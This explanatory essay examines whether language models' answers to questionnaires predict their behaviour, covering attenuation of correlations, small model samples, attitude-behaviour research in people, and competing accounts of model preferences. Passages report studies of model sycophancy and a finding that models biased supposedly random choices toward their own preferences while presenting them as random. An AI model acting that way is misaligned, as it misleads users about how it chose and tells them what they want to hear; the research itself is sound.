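observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variance between models that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.38. By Jung and colleagues' labels, the true correlation is strong, but noise makes the observed one weak. Their reliability figures can't be used in the formula because they count unchanged answers, and a model can change many answers and still keep its place among the other models.

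Attenuation only pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can't explain the negative correlation between the racism test and the housing recommendations.

### Few models, and similar ones

Correlations also shrink when the models are too alike, just as height predicts little about who plays best among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. If the true positions of the models in the attenuation example were half as spread out, the true correlation would fall from 0.7 to 0.44. Reliability would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.2 for the questionnaire and from 0.6 to 0.49 for the task, because the differences between models would shrink while the errors stayed the same size. The observed correlation would then be about 0.14.

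Real models are about this similar. Barmettler compared Smartvote answers and found that average agreement was 92.3% among 19 leading models from different families and 88.6% among members of the same party. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may get worse.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The correlation between the models' Smartvote positions and the side they favoured in the referendums was −0.25. An approximate 95% interval comes from

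arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

where r is the correlation and n is the number of models. For eight models this gives −0.26 ± 0.88, which converts back to a range from roughly −0.8 to 0.55. The range includes 0.38, so the Swiss result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.7 and the reliabilities above. It is also compatible with a strong negative correlation.

A study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38, and more than 400 for a correlation of 0.14. Models from the same company add less information because they share data and training methods. This is only a partial defence of questionnaires, because if models really are so similar, even a valid questionnaire is of little use for choosing between them.

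The best evidence that models' rankings on questionnaires fail to predict their rankings in behavior comes from traits other than politics. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about chatbot habits, such as refusing ambiguous requests, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each measuring one trait. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to everyday requests on the same five traits.

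| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

If all five true correlations were 0.7, ratings this reliable would produce an average observed correlation of about 0.45. The actual average was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), a gap too large for noise to explain.

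Verbosity may be an exception, but the correction doesn't make that result any more certain. The correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, but the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Correcting both ends by the same factor gives a range from about −0.3 to above 1, the highest value a correlation can have.

The models' scores hardly changed between runs, so the stability premise held. The disposition premise looks weaker, because when Contreras also described concrete scenarios and asked the models what they would do, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions. Self-description helped somewhat to predict verbosity but not guardedness, and political lean might resemble either one.

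### The same dispute about people

Social psychologists argued for decades over whether people's attitudes predict what they do. In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses. Only one turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no.

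LaPiere's 1934 study, which became the standard example of attitudes failing to predict behaviour, documents a shift in the average response. Nearly every business said no by letter and yes in person. With so little variation in either response, nobody could test whether the businesses most hostile by letter were also the least welcoming in person. Refusing a couple standing at the desk is also harder than refusing imaginary guests by post, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk.

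In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the research on attitudes and behaviour and found that correlations between the two rarely exceeded 0.30. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that attitudes predict acts well when both are equally specific about the action, its target, the context and the time. For example, someone's attitude to recycling their bottles this week is a much better predictor of whether they will do it than their general concern for the environment.

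Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that prediction also improves when researchers average many acts, since any single act depends on much besides the person. Suppose an attitude correlates at 0.2 with each act, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another. The attitude's correlation with the average of 20 acts is

0.2 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.53

### Which remedies work for models

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested Ajzen's remedy on 11 models. They compared broad personality items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with items about the exact task, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, the correlation between broad traits and specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, while the correlation between specific intentions and behaviour reaches about 0.47.

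Broad traits correlated with the models' behaviour at no more than 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The specific items did better, at least when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
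| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions therefore help predict behavior, but for sycophancy they helped only while the model's answers were still in the prompt. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models described their sycophancy much as they did in a shared conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior in the two settings was uncorrelated (−0.02). Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behavior in separate conversations.

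In the implicit bias results, the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its responses were. This pattern is odd but consistent, and researchers can still use a stable negative correlation for prediction if they already know it is negative.

Each of these correlations compares runs of a single model, so they don't help anyone choose between models. The runs differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy the questions described. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it, so some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire acting as an instruction.

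In political research, Ajzen's remedy would mean asking the model how it would summarise a rent-control bill for a tenant, instead of whether it agrees with rent control. None of the studies above tried this.

Epstein's remedy is easy to apply to models, but averaging 100 runs of one prompt removes only random variation. To follow his argument, researchers would need to average over different tasks, such as writing letters, summaries and advice on many topics. Even that may not be enough, since Contreras used 20 different requests and the self-descriptions still didn't match the ratings for most traits.

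### Do models have coherent preferences?

Researchers also disagree about what a questionnaire could be measuring. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models grow. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a noise level σ, so that

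P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a value of 1, y has a value of 0 and both have a noise level of 1, the model prefers x about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. Most models' preferences on 150 American policies clustered together on the left. When asked to answer in free text, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That supports inferring behaviour from preferences, although a famous painting might come first in both tests for almost any respondent.

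*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the method with 50 outcomes and five models, but had the models choose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall rankings correlated at 0.96 between contexts, partly because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and a wide range inflates a correlation. About 61% of the outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed between contexts by a factor of 2.47.

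Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences motivate models. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Texts written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect better work.

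This is strong evidence against the idea that models work harder for what they prefer, but a model can be politically biased without varying its effort. It could write equally polished essays for every cause and still recommend one party's policies. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) also found that preferences carried over to another task. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, while mostly presenting the choice as random. For these models, stated preferences predicted choices that should have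 been unbiased, but the result concerns how each model ranks activities rather than how the models rank against each other.

### Role play and profiles

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose a different account, in which a chatbot plays whatever character the text so far suggests. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model, unlike a person, need not have chosen an object at the start. If it generates its final answer several times, it may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies. On this view, a questionnaire draws out the kind of character who would answer a questionnaire, and a request for a blog post may draw out a different one.

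The role-play account fits both the large effect of a conservative asker and the collapse of the sycophancy correlation in separate conversations. It doesn't imply that answers are unstable, because post-training may give the model one default character that appears in most settings.

A third view is that a model's political position is a profile, with separate values for different tasks and users. Trhlik and colleagues describe preferences this way, as a family of stances that depends on context. A model might be centre-left on questionnaires, centrist in referendums and further right with conservative users, and none of these alone would be its true position.

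### One individual or a population

Reliability also depends on whether researchers treat a model as an individual or as a population. Suppose a model answers "agree" in 60 of 100 runs when asked whether the government should build more public housing. If the model is treated as an individual, it is undecided, and the variation between runs is measurement error. If it is treated as a population, 60% of its members agree, and the variation is part of the result.

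*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers haven't agreed on whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, and analyses models both ways. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers who treat models as individuals need many models to assess a test. Those who treat a model as a population can create many respondents from it with persona prompts, but their results depend on how faithfully the model plays each persona. Jung and colleagues treat models as individuals and note that it is unclear what a proper sample of models would look like.

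In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found a way to test part of this. Suppose a model has one ranking plus random noise. If it prefers A to B two-thirds of the time and B to C two-thirds of the time, it must prefer A to C at least two-thirds of the time. If it instead picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random each time, the first two rates are still two-thirds, but it prefers A to C only one-third of the time.

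Nearly all the comparisons run on seven open models broke the rule that answers would follow if they came from a single noisy ranking. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while it took about five to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's. It took only 2.6 to describe the answers of a crowd of real people.

Needing about five rankings doesn't show that DeepSeek contains five moral outlooks, because OLMo 3 7B also needed about five to compare the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. A model might judge some pairs by how famous the cities are and others by what it knows about their states. Chawla and colleagues mention that weighing different features in different comparisons can produce such patterns, but they model only a mixture of rankings.

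A model without a memory feature carries nothing from one conversation to the next. If a model is a population, each member therefore lasts only as long as the text that brought it out. This could explain why self-reports predicted sycophancy within a conversation but not across conversations. Another possible explanation is a tendency to stay consistent with answers that are still in the prompt.

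### Experiments that could separate the positions

Coherent preferences, role play and profiles predict different results if researchers change the task and the audience separately:

| Position | New task, same audience | Same task, new audience |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | The model keeps its position | The model keeps its position |
| Role play | It keeps its position if the prompt implies the same character | It changes position to fit the new character |
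| Profile | It may change, and does so again on a retest | It may change, and does so again on a retest |

Most studies change the task and the audience at the same time. For example, a questionnaire with no stated user differs in both from a reply to a worried tenant, so role play and profiles explain a mismatch between the two equally well.

A better experiment would put about 100 policy issues to each model as a questionnaire item, a vote, an essay and a request for advice, and repeat each task for several audiences. Researchers could then check, within one model, whether its position on each issue carries over from the questionnaire to the other tasks. The shortage of models would not limit the sample, which would consist of issues. Röttger and colleagues did something similar when they compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to the same 62 propositions, but both formats asked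 for an opinion. Using two independent sets of prompts for each combination would also let researchers estimate the reliabilities used in the attenuation formula.

If positions stayed the same across every task and audience, that would be evidence that models have coherent preferences. If they changed with the audience in much the same way in all models, role play would be the better explanation. The results would support the profile view only if the changes differed from model to model and recurred with the second set of prompts. The profiles would also have to predict positions for combinations of task and audience that the researchers held back, because a profile with a separate value for every prompt could fit any result.

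In Trhlik's study, the five models also compared countries, for example on which has better "vibes", and the context affected their answers. Every model ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when it was writing a video blog, and lower than usual when the prompt gave no context. We would expect a shared shift like this if the models were playing roles. But the models also differed in their overall leanings, with Mistral, Qwen and Claude favouring the Global South on subjective questions, so the context didn't fully determine the rankings.
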